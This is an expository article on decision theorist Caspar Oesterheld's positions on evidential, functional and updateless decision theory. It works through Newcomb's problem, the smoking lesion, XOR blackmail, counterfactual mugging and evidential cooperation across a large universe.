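# Caspar Oesterheld on functional and updateless decision theory

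## What do evidential, functional and updateless decision theory disagree about?

Caspar Oesterheld is a decision theorist who works on Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice gives evidence about things it cannot cause. He favours evidential decision theory (EDT), one of the two traditional theories of rational choice in such cases. In 2017 he introduced the idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, that agents in distant parts of the universe have reason to cooperate because they reason alike. He has also commented on two newer theories that recommend the same choices as EDT in some cases: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT).

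All of these theories start from expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest sum. The probabilities depend on the option, and the theories differ over what "depend" means. Causal decision theory (CDT), EDT's traditional rival, takes the dependence to be "causal rather than merely evidential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. For most choices this makes no difference, since an act is usually evidence for an outcome only when it helps to bring that outcome about. The theories give different recommendations when somebody has predicted the choice, or when another agent is reasoning in the same way.

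A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that her decision computes, wherever that function is computed. Yudkowsky proposed a forerunner of FDT, timeless decision theory (TDT), in 2010. UDT, which Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates policies, each of which specifies an act for every possible observation. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best from her prior, the beliefs she held before observing anything.

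In symbols, with *U(o)* for the value of an outcome *o*, each agent maximises a different sum:

- CDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · U(*o*), where do(*a*) means setting the act to *a* from outside and leaving alone everything the act does not cause.
- EDT: Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), an ordinary conditional probability.
- FDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*f*(*x*) = *a*)) · U(*o*), where *f* is the agent's decision function and *x* its input.
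- UDT: Σ P₀(*o* | *π*) · U(*o*), where *π* is a whole policy and P₀ the prior.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent can take either an opaque box B alone or both box B and a transparent box A, which holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and otherwise left box B empty.

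An EDT agent treats each option as a piece of news and asks how much money she should expect on hearing it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. With these prizes, the evidential calculation favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

A CDT agent reasons that box B is already full or empty, and that nothing she does now can change the probability *q* that it is full. By her reckoning, taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. She therefore takes both, but the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so she typically leaves with $1,000.

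The FDT agent gets the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor has an accurate model of her, so the predictor has in effect also run the function that produces her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither influences the other. So when the FDT agent imagines her decision function returning "two boxes", she imagines a box B that is 99% likely to be empty. A UDT agent also one-boxes. She observes nothing relevant before choosing, so her policies here are just the two acts, and taking one box looks better from the prior.

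Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer, but they argue that the predictor rewards irrationality and that an agent should not be blamed for meeting such a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays according to the predicted choice, not the method behind it, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. CDT's answer has remained the more popular one among philosophers. A survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Oesterheld cites in his 2017 paper on cooperation, found about 30% for two-boxing and 20% for one-boxing, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both boxes.

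### Which dependence counts

CDT disagrees with the other theories on Newcomb's problem, but EDT and FDT agree. To separate those two, Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking. Of those with the lesion, 99% get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. On the usual reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke.

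The FDT agent relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, the relation between two things whose outputs vary together because they compute the same function. The predictor's forecast depends subjunctively on the agent's decision function. The lesion computes nothing about her, so its link with smoking is only statistical, and the FDT agent assigns the same probability to cancer whether or not she smokes. Subjunctive dependence is therefore broader than causal dependence, because it includes the predictor, and narrower than evidential dependence, because it excludes the lesion.

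Whether EDT gives the bad advice is disputed. According to the "tickle defence", an agent who can feel her urge to smoke already has the evidence about the lesion, so she learns nothing more about it from the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a version of EDT built on this defence recommends smoking, but they add that it also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and they rest their case against EDT on other examples. If the defence works, FDT and EDT give the same verdict in the best-known case in which FDT is said to beat EDT, and much depends on what the agent knows about her own motives.

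### From what state of information

Now suppose that box B, the large box, is also transparent, and that the agent sees it is empty. The predictor never errs, and fills the large box only for agents who would leave the small box behind even if they saw the large one empty. Abram Demski (2026) uses this variant, known as transparent Newcomb, in *Coherent Care* to show what updatelessness adds. CDT and EDT agents both take the $1,000, because they know the large box is empty and so are choosing between $1,000 and nothing. A UDT agent would leave the small box. Agents with that policy find the large box full, so it is the better policy when judged from the prior.

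CDT and EDT agree here, so their disagreement with UDT cannot be about the kind of dependence. They judge the choice using everything the agent has since learned, while UDT judges it from an earlier state of information. An updateless agent still takes her observations into account. In Oesterheld's 2017 example, anyone planning ahead would decide to throw an apple away if it tastes foul, which also seems best after the first bite. The two standpoints lead to different acts only in unusual cases, mostly ones in which a predictor responds to what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

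Updatelessness is a separate feature, so it can be added to EDT. Updateless EDT applies the evidential rule to whole policies, evaluated from the prior, rather than to single acts after observation. It shares EDT's account of dependence and UDT's account of information, and it recommends the same choice as UDT in transparent Newcomb.

Demski argues against the view that the two camps are not really in conflict and that UDT is simply EDT's criterion applied to policies, which he sums up as "Ask a different question, get a different answer". The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives a similar explanation of the long disagreement between academic decision theorists and the writers on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the work on UDT appeared. Demski defines a decision problem as something into which one can insert different decision procedures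 and measure how each performs, provided that the beliefs it supplies to the agent fit the situation. By that measure, the procedure that leaves the small box is simply better, because it earns more on average. But he acknowledges that a UDT agent needs a prior to go back to, whereas a CDT or EDT agent can decide from her present beliefs, and that it is unclear what a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should already contain.

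### Why the labels mislead

The names of the theories do not line up neatly with these two questions. In 2021, Rob Bensinger published a conversation titled *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. The participants came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked for a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Demski, then at MIRI, answered that FDT is a framework, which "may or may not be updateless", whereas updateless EDT is a specific theory. He added that FDT without updatelessness is basically TDT.

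Bensinger disagreed about the history. He said the 2017 paper was meant to cover only updateless theories and to stay neutral between evidential conditionals and causal-style counterfactuals, but conceded that it had not made this neutrality clear. Carlsmith, for example, had been reading FDT as "updateless CDT", and the do-operator in its formula encourages that reading. Soares recalled that Dai, who invented UDT, did not endorse the paper's focus on causal graphs and wanted something closer to evidential conditioning, applied under uncertainty about logical facts.

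Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, separated three questions, namely whether to follow CDT or EDT, whether an agent should identify with her physical body or with her algorithm, and whether she should be updateless. He said that FDT's central claim is that she should identify with her algorithm. Demski took this to mean that one should think as if one controlled all instances of oneself. He considered this claim widely accepted among people who had thought hard about the subject, and the other two questions still open. Garrabrant said he partly held the view that an ideal reasoner would follow an updateless form of EDT and identify with its algorithm.

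| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Dependence that counts | State of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Single acts | Causal | After observation |
| EDT | Single acts | Evidential | After observation |
| Updateless EDT | Policies | Evidential | Prior |
| TDT | Outputs of her decision function | Subjunctive | After observation |
| FDT | Outputs of her decision function | Subjunctive | Prior, on Bensinger's account; open, on Demski's |
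| UDT | Policies | Unsettled; Dai leans evidential, on Soares's account | Prior |

Preferring EDT to FDT may therefore mean rejecting subjunctive dependence, updatelessness, or both. It may also mean very little if "FDT" refers to the neutral framework that Bensinger described.

### Where Oesterheld comes in

Oesterheld surveyed the field before he publicly took a side. In *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, a January 2017 blog post, he wrote that even the seemingly obvious basics of decision theory are "fiercely debated". In *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, published on his blog that June, he tried to list and partly categorise every theory proposed since Newcomb's problem appeared, "including obscure, unpublished ones".

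In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (August 2017), Oesterheld argued that agents who reason alike should cooperate even where they cannot affect one another. He called the arguments against CDT "much more convincing" than those in its favour, but did not choose a replacement. He listed EDT, FDT, TDT and UDT among the candidates, along with several revisions of CDT by academic philosophers, and took an "impartial stance" between the theories under which his argument works. He also treated updatelessness as a separate dimension along which decision theories can vary, as the MIRI researchers did four years later.

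The paper's conclusion did not depend on EDT in particular, so its neutrality is weak evidence about his own preference. Other work from these years leans towards EDT. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) showed that an agent who learns in this way ends up following EDT, a result he called trivial to prove but useful for understanding the theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, he argued with MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues that an altruist who is unsure between CDT and EDT should act on EDT even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely to be right. Both texts strengthen the case for EDT over CDT, but the wager does not compare EDT with FDT, and reading either text as a verdict on FDT would be a guess.

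In February 2023, Oesterheld described himself as "partial to evidential decision theory". This mild endorsement bears only on the dependence question. An evidentialist can be updateless or not, so the remark leaves open how he would choose in transparent Newcomb.

Readers have to piece together Oesterheld's views on FDT and UDT from texts of unequal weight. These include the 2017 paper, blog posts, his LessWrong posts and his comments on other people's posts. He has also co-written papers on games with imperfect recall, in which players forget what they once knew, including a 2024 paper with Emanuel Tewolde and others that is listed in the bibliography ML Anthology. A forum comment may record only what he thought when he wrote it, and a theorem in a joint paper commits him to the mathematics but not necessarily to a philosophical view.

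In an October 2023 interview on the research podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked whether some of Oesterheld's work on bargaining was a roundabout way of reaching FDT. Oesterheld said maybe, but that FDT and UDT are "not fully specified", especially when several agents interact. He described their common goal as removing the need for precommitment, so that an agent already acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. He said it is very unclear what this means when a game has several equilibria.

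## Where does Oesterheld agree with functional decision theory about correlated decisions, and where does he depart from it?

Oesterheld and the inventors of FDT agree that an agent should consider what her choice implies about others who reason as she does, even when she cannot affect them. They disagree about how she should work out those implications, and in a few cases this leads to different choices.

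### The donation game

Oesterheld opens his 2017 paper on cooperation with a game adapted from one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives the player $5. Each player cares only about her own money. The letter explains that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

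| What the players do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate | 19 × $2 = $38 each |
| All 20 defect | $5 each |
| One defects, 19 cooperate | $43 for the defector |
| One cooperates, 19 defect | $0 for the cooperator |

Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. CDT agents therefore all defect and go home with $5 each.

An EDT agent also treats her choice as evidence about what the others will do. Suppose she thinks each of them cooperates with probability *r* if she cooperates, and with probability *s* if she defects. Cooperating is worth $38 × *r*, and defecting is worth $38 × *s* + $5. She cooperates if *r* − *s* is more than 5/38, or about 0.13, so she can cooperate even when the correlation is far from perfect.

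Oesterheld starts with the extreme case of a player whose fellow players are exact copies of her. If they decide deterministically, they must all choose as she does, so she is choosing between $38 and $5. Small differences, such as a lost childhood memory or a letter in another font, would barely weaken the correlation. He adds that if he really received such a letter, he would not expect his choice to settle the others' with near certainty.

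Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion about a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. The FDT agent asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude, and she cooperates. Hofstadter had defended his argument in much the same way. He pointed out that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it, and that everyone who figures it out correctly gets the same answer.

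Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Oesterheld wrote in 2017 that it works in most non-causal decision theories, meaning theories that consider what a decision would tell the agent as well as what it would cause. In the donation game, the decision tells the agent about the other players. EDT agents take this information into account through conditional probabilities, and FDT agents through the function they share. In a July 2023 comment, Oesterheld wrote that agents will cooperate if they believe they share the same beliefs and the same algorithm, whether that is EDT or FDT.

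### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few applications on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. But if the universe is vast, or one of many, there are probably other beings who think about such problems as we do and whom we cannot observe.

Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can gain one more unit of what she values, or produce 100 units of value for distant agents with other goals, for instance by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of both art and suffering. If the two reason alike, each agent's choice to help is evidence that the other helps too, and both do better by helping. This is evidential cooperation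 in large worlds (ECL), which he called multiverse-wide superrationality in his 2017 paper.

The correlations can be weak if there are enough agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us on this decision. If a billion others do, and our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

FDT is compatible with the same idea. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species independently developing and adopting the same theory of rational choice, and they deny that the link between them must be causal. But FDT may support less of this cooperation than EDT, because it counts only subjunctive dependence, not every correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor's errors weaken this dependence without eliminating it, but they set aside the question of how an agent should identify such dependencies.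 So it is unclear how much weight FDT gives to an alien whose reasoning is only roughly like ours.

### Logical correlation and common causes

A common objection to reasoning from correlations is that it seems to give bad medical advice. Oesterheld, who had been posting about such cases since 2015, answers it using an example of Yudkowsky's. In this example, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. The reason is a gene, CGTA, that causes both the abscesses and a tendency to chew gum. Chewing itself is protective:

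| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew | 99% die | 11% die |

Someone who treats chewing as evidence of the gene will avoid gum, even though it would help her in either case.

Oesterheld replies that the gum correlation differs in kind from the one in the donation game. It comes from a common cause, since the gene influences both the decision and the disease. The correlation in the donation game comes from the similarity of the players' decision algorithms. He suggests viewing it as logical, since one agent's cooperation implies that every other implementation of her algorithm cooperates too. One can therefore ignore the gene and still cooperate with similar reasoners. He points out that several theories do this, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT.

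This is essentially the distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between predictors and lesions. It protects superrationality, but not EDT, from the objection, because an EDT agent has no rule for ignoring correlations that come from a common cause.

Oesterheld therefore also argues that an EDT agent may chew the gum anyway. The people in the study presumably did not know that chewing helps, so the gene probably worked by giving them an intuitive desire to chew. An agent who has read the study and applies EDT decides for a different reason. Once she knows that reason, her choice gives her no further evidence about her genes. He compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain if you already know the sprinkler was on.

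In statistical terms, her reasons "screen off" the gene from the act. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying the gene whatever she decides, her risk of death is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she does not, so EDT recommends chewing.

Oesterheld acknowledges that this reply depends on how the gene works. If the gene influenced how people reason about medical studies, and not just their cravings, the agent's conclusion could still be evidence about whether she has it. Screening off also doesn't remove the correlation between players' decisions in the donation game, because the agent's reasons for cooperating are what she has in common with the other players.

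Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this about the smoking lesion, which has the same structure. They note that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. The problem therefore requires that the agent's statistics come from people who decide differently from her, and that she not know this. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Oesterheld wrote in September 2017 that problems of this type do not refute EDT, so the two sides nearly agree on this argument.

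### Which agents count as the same?

To apply this reasoning, an agent needs to know whose decisions correlate with hers. Oesterheld's general rule is that if you act only because of some reason, your act gives you no evidence about agents who do not know or care about that reason. A superrational cooperator learns nothing about players who dismiss superrationality. A player named Dennis also can't gain an advantage by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because the other players don't care about his selfish reasons for it, though each of them could invent a similar rule in her own favour.

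Beyond this, Oesterheld suspected that there is no simple method. He thought the answer would have to come from general solutions to decision theory and to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent who is part of the world should assign probabilities to models of it. To do so, she has to find herself in each model.

In a September 2017 post, *Naturalized induction*, he treated this as a problem for EDT itself. In one example, two similar agents with the same goals each have a button. The first agent's button creates one unit of value, and the second agent's destroys 50. You know that the first agent is an instance of you. If you are sure that you are not the second agent, CDT recommends pressing. EDT does not, because if you press, the second agent probably will too.

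In another version, the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. EDT's recommendation then also depends on whether the second agent counts as you. If she does, you might be in her world and should not press. If she does not, your existence shows that her world is not the actual one, so pressing is safe.

Oesterheld doubted that there is an objective answer to which physical objects are the agent, because he suspected that there is no fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. To avoid the question, he proposed a variant of EDT in which the agent pretends to be a non-physical "logical zombie" added to every world model. She then considers only how the zombie's choice correlates with events in the physical world. He called this "probably the most natural evidentialist logical decision theory", a description that places it in the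 same family as FDT.

Oesterheld was not fully convinced by this proposal. In the example with two worlds, the agent never presses the button, even if the second world obviously contains nobody like her. But the proposal shows how close he was willing to come to FDT. As he understood it, most researchers at MIRI preferred a version in which the abstract agent "logically causes" what her physical instances do, while his version needs only correlation. In the comments on the post, he said that people had abandoned EDT mainly for reasons he did not endorse, such as the medical cases.

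Oesterheld's doubt about algorithms may also be a problem for FDT, although he did not say so in the post. If there is no fact about what a physical system computes, it is unclear when two systems are subjunctively dependent, though their decisions can still be correlated.

### Conditional probabilities and impossible worlds

An FDT agent has to ask what would happen if her decision function gave a different output. But logic fixes a function's output on a given input. If hers returns "one box", a world in which it returns "two boxes" on the same input is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to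 be logically false.

While an EDT agent is still unsure what she will do, she can work out what to expect if she takes each act, using the same probabilities she uses for everything else, so she does not need these impossible suppositions.

Oesterheld favors this approach in several short texts. In a January 2017 post, he argued that outcomes which cannot happen are irrelevant to a decision. For example, if Newcomb's predictor is perfect, nobody takes both boxes and finds the million, yet the CDT agent's argument for two-boxing relies on comparing that outcome with others. A reader of the post suggested restricting the principle to outcomes that are impossible when the agent decides, because what is impossible depends on what she knows. In a February 2023 comment on counterfactuals, Oesterheld again objected to guiding choices by impossible worlds.

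The principle counts against CDT more directly than against FDT. With a perfect predictor, an FDT agent also ignores the outcome in which she takes both boxes and finds the million. The worlds she imagines are impossible only because her function does not return the output she is considering, and she does not know that until she has decided.

In his May 2017 post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, Oesterheld asked whether defenders of CDT, and many others who reject EDT, are in effect trying to out-predict the conditional probabilities they themselves accept. An FDT agent arguably does this in the smoking lesion problem, where she sets aside a statistical link she believes in.

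Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents should not use conditional probabilities to evaluate their options. In their view, CDT agents take too few correlations into account when they imagine each option, and EDT agents take too many. Suppose an agent can have either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. The probability of anything given that she takes the $100 is then undefined, so EDT cannot recommend taking the $100.

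Adding a little uncertainty does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a cosmic ray very occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what she otherwise would, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. An EDT agent who expected to take the $100 would take it by the same reasoning, but EDT does not rule out the bad belief.

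Decision theorists on LessWrong call a similar difficulty the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10, and she takes the $5 because she has concluded that taking the $10 would be worse. Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a formal version, in which the agent relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If she never takes the $10, she never observes the result of taking it, so nothing corrects her mistake.

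Oesterheld acknowledged the problem in *Naturalized induction*, saying that his logical variant of EDT inherits it, and he cited Garrabrant's post in 2023. Both EDT and FDT have difficulty with acts the agent will not take. EDT has the advantage that ordinary probability theory supplies the probabilities whenever the agent is unsure what she will do, but this does not show that they are the right ones to act on.

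Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the philosopher David Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". But they argue that Newcomb's problem cannot show this, since FDT gives the same verdict there, and that a convincing case against EDT must be one where EDT and FDT disagree.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of this kind is XOR blackmail, which takes its name from the logical operation "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and what the agent would do if she received a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true:

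- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and that if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays.

Now suppose the risk of termites is 1% and the predictor never errs, and compare the two policies before any letter arrives:

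| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes; lose $1,000 | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter; lose nothing | Letter comes; lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

FDT agents refuse to pay because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. It only makes the letter come when the house is fine, at an average cost of $990. Updateless EDT agents also refuse, because before the letter arrives, the risk of termites is 1% whether their policy is to pay or refuse.

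Neither of Oesterheld's answers to the gum problem helps an ordinary EDT agent here. No gene or other common cause links paying to termites, and the termites are not running her algorithm. Paying and termites are correlated only once she knows that the letter has come, because the predictor's rule for sending it depends on both. The correlation remains even if she knows her own reasons, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

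A CDT agent treats the letter as evidence but refuses to pay because paying cannot affect the termites. An updateless EDT agent also refuses, because she uses the conditional probabilities she had before the letter arrived. The case is therefore a serious objection to EDT that updates on observations, but it gives no reason to prefer FDT, with its impossible suppositions, to updateless EDT.

A commenter on *Naturalized induction* noted that an EDT agent would commit in advance not to pay. The commenter added that even ordinary EDT might refuse to pay if the agent could be inside the predictor's simulation. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, a post on Oesterheld's blog, Treutlein (2017) explains that this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless" because she does not yet know where in the problem she is.

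Oesterheld's view on XOR blackmail has to be inferred. In *Naturalized induction* he wrote that EDT's lack of updatelessness does not leave "a lot of room for disagreement", because EDT recommends switching to updatelessness immediately. An agent that had switched before the letter came would refuse to pay.

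## Does Oesterheld think an evidential agent should be updateless?

In 2017, Oesterheld thought an evidential agent should be updateless. In his paper on multiverse-wide cooperation, he advised readers to build updatelessness into their intuitions about decision theory. He argued that an evidential agent who thinks ahead would choose to become updateless. It is harder to settle whether an agent who has not thought ahead should also act updatelessly, and his later remarks are more guarded.

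### When information does harm

The argument begins with a variation on the donation game. A player has written "C" on a postcard and taken it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and tells her that the staff have bet on these games for years and now predict them almost perfectly. The worker says that 18 of the 19 other players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back the card with a pen.

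If she trusts the forecast, her own choice barely changes how many cooperators she expects. Cooperating is then worth $2 and defecting $7, so an EDT agent defects. So many players defect because each has heard a similar forecast and reasoned in the same way. They would also defect if each were told that all 19 others will cooperate, because cooperating would then be worth $38 and defecting $43.

Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", refining a phrase from the writer Paul Almond. A player who knows nothing about the others can treat her choice as evidence about them, but she loses that evidence once she hears the forecast. She can protect herself by committing beforehand to cooperate whatever the worker says. Players who think as she does will probably make the same commitment.

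In his second example, counterfactual mugging, the harmful information is about a coin. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before she knows the result, a commitment to pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while an agent who would refuse gets nothing either way. Once she has seen tails, the $10,000 is out of reach. An EDT agent then compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and keeps her money.

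### From one commitment to a general rule

Oesterheld moves from these cases to updatelessness in four steps:

1. Before the information arrives, an EDT agent expects to do better if she commits herself.
2. Instead of making a separate commitment for every such problem, she can make a single general one: always do what she would have committed to before receiving the new information.
3. An agent who has made this commitment is updateless about everything she learns from then on.
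4. Someone who had reasoned correctly about decision theory all along would therefore pay Omega and cooperate at the post office, even if she had never made a commitment about either problem.

The first three steps are sound if the agent can really bind herself. The fourth can mean two things. If it describes an agent who made the general commitment earlier, it follows from the third, because her general rule covers problems she never thought of. But it might also describe an agent who made no commitment and first thinks about the matter when the coin already shows tails. The argument doesn't apply to her, because according to EDT she should have committed earlier, but paying now would cost her $100 and bring her nothing.

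Oesterheld seems to have seen this limit. In a side note, he mentions that other justifications for updatelessness suggest paying even if the agent has never considered committing herself. One of them, by Benja Fallenstein, uses the idea of "logical zombies", which Oesterheld used a month later in his own variant of EDT. He relied on precommitment because he found these other justifications more complicated and not well established. The 2017 paper therefore makes a strong case for becoming updateless now, but a weaker one for paying Omega if you haven't already become updateless.

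### Why an evidentialist commits more often

CDT agents also have reason to make some of these commitments. Suppose Omega announces that it will copy the agent tonight and have her play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, for a thousand times the usual stakes. It gives her a book that teaches how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. A CDT agent who cares only about her own money will read the book and commit to cooperating, because the copies do not exist yet and her commitment today will cause all of them to cooperate.

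If Omega had copied her yesterday, she would have no such reason, because nothing she does now can affect the copies. An EDT agent would still commit, because her commitment is evidence about what they will do. The same difference appears in counterfactual mugging:

| What has happened when the agent considers committing | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Omega has not yet modelled her, and she does not know the result | Commit | Commit |
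| Omega has already modelled her, and the coin is still to be tossed | Don't commit | Commit |
| Omega has already modelled her, and the coin has landed unseen | Don't commit | Commit |
| She has seen tails | Don't commit | Don't commit |

The third row shows that timing itself does not matter to an EDT agent. Oesterheld notes that she would still gain by committing long after the coin has landed, provided she has not learned the result. A CDT agent gains only by committing before Omega makes its model.

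This matters for ECL because distant agents are not copies of anyone's future self, so a CDT agent's commitments generally give her no reason to cooperate with them. Oesterheld allows a weaker version of ECL if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since some of those agents would be descendants of her present self.

### Setting the weights before the facts are in

Oesterheld also uses updatelessness in ECL. In his scheme, cooperating agents all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone the same expected gain. But expected gains depend on what the agents know, so new information can make the weights look unfair.

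He illustrates this with a remote-controlled cake machine. Agent 1 values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and Agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each can press only one of two buttons. One sends cake to herself, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other agent. Today neither knows which flavour the machine makes, but tomorrow they will learn that it is vanilla.

To put numbers on the example, suppose that the selfish button sends one unit of cake, that the less-liked flavour is worth 1 per unit, and that both flavours were equally likely at the start:

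| Rule | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Expected value for each on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights chosen on day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On day one, both agents prefer equal weights, which give all the cake to whoever likes that flavour more. On day two, Agent 1 gets nothing and would have done better with no deal. Doubling the weight on her utility is then the more natural choice, so that each agent sends cake to the other. But if both expect to revise the weights this way, each loses 0.4 in expectation on day one.

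Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit to the original weights. He doubts that the weights in ECL would shift much in practice, because an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse to justify a large change. If some information would shift them, he thinks it is important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they learn it. His example is a civilisation that discovers how to "reprogram" parts of the multiverse and is then tempted to stop compromising.

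### More guarded remarks in 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, Oesterheld noted that an EDT agent avoids looking into transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb forecasts what the agent will actually do. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because that gets her $1,000 more, so she should expect to find the large box empty. If she shuts her eyes and takes only the large box, she should expect $1,000,000, so she prefers not to look, even though looking is free.

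This is the postal worker's lesson again, and it does not count against updatelessness. If anything, an agent who has to avoid free information has a reason to become updateless, because then she could look safely. Refusing to look also fails in the version where the predictor asks what she would do if she saw an empty box, because there she needs a different policy.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an agent who can change her incentives in advance, using an escrow arrangement that makes two-boxing unattractive to her later self. If she plans around what she will later prefer, she uses the escrow and then takes one box. An agent who sticks to her plans can take one box without it.

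In March 2023, Oesterheld called it debatable whether an agent may judge her choice from an earlier perspective. He added that EDT one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem without doing so. This sounds less favorable to updatelessness than the 2017 paper, but the two are compatible. One can hold that an EDT agent should commit herself to updatelessness and still doubt that an agent who never made that commitment should act as if she had.

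Oesterheld seems to be expressing caution in these remarks rather than a change of mind, though this is an inference. He withdraws the earlier argument in neither of them, and the doubt he raised in 2023 concerns the point that argument leaves open. In an online comment, a fellow evidentialist described the version of EDT they both favoured as ordinary EDT with some version of updatelessness, which is second-hand evidence but consistent with this reading.

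### The objection from guaranteed payoffs

William MacAskill, Oesterheld's co-author on *The Evidentialist's Wager*, rejects the earlier perspective. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the one that gives her the most utility.

MacAskill's example is a choice between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying so. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, because agents who choose Left almost always find no bomb there and save $100.

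MacAskill uses the principle against FDT, but it also rules out paying Omega, since an agent who has seen tails knows it would lose $100 for nothing by paying. Updateless EDT pays, so it violates the principle too.

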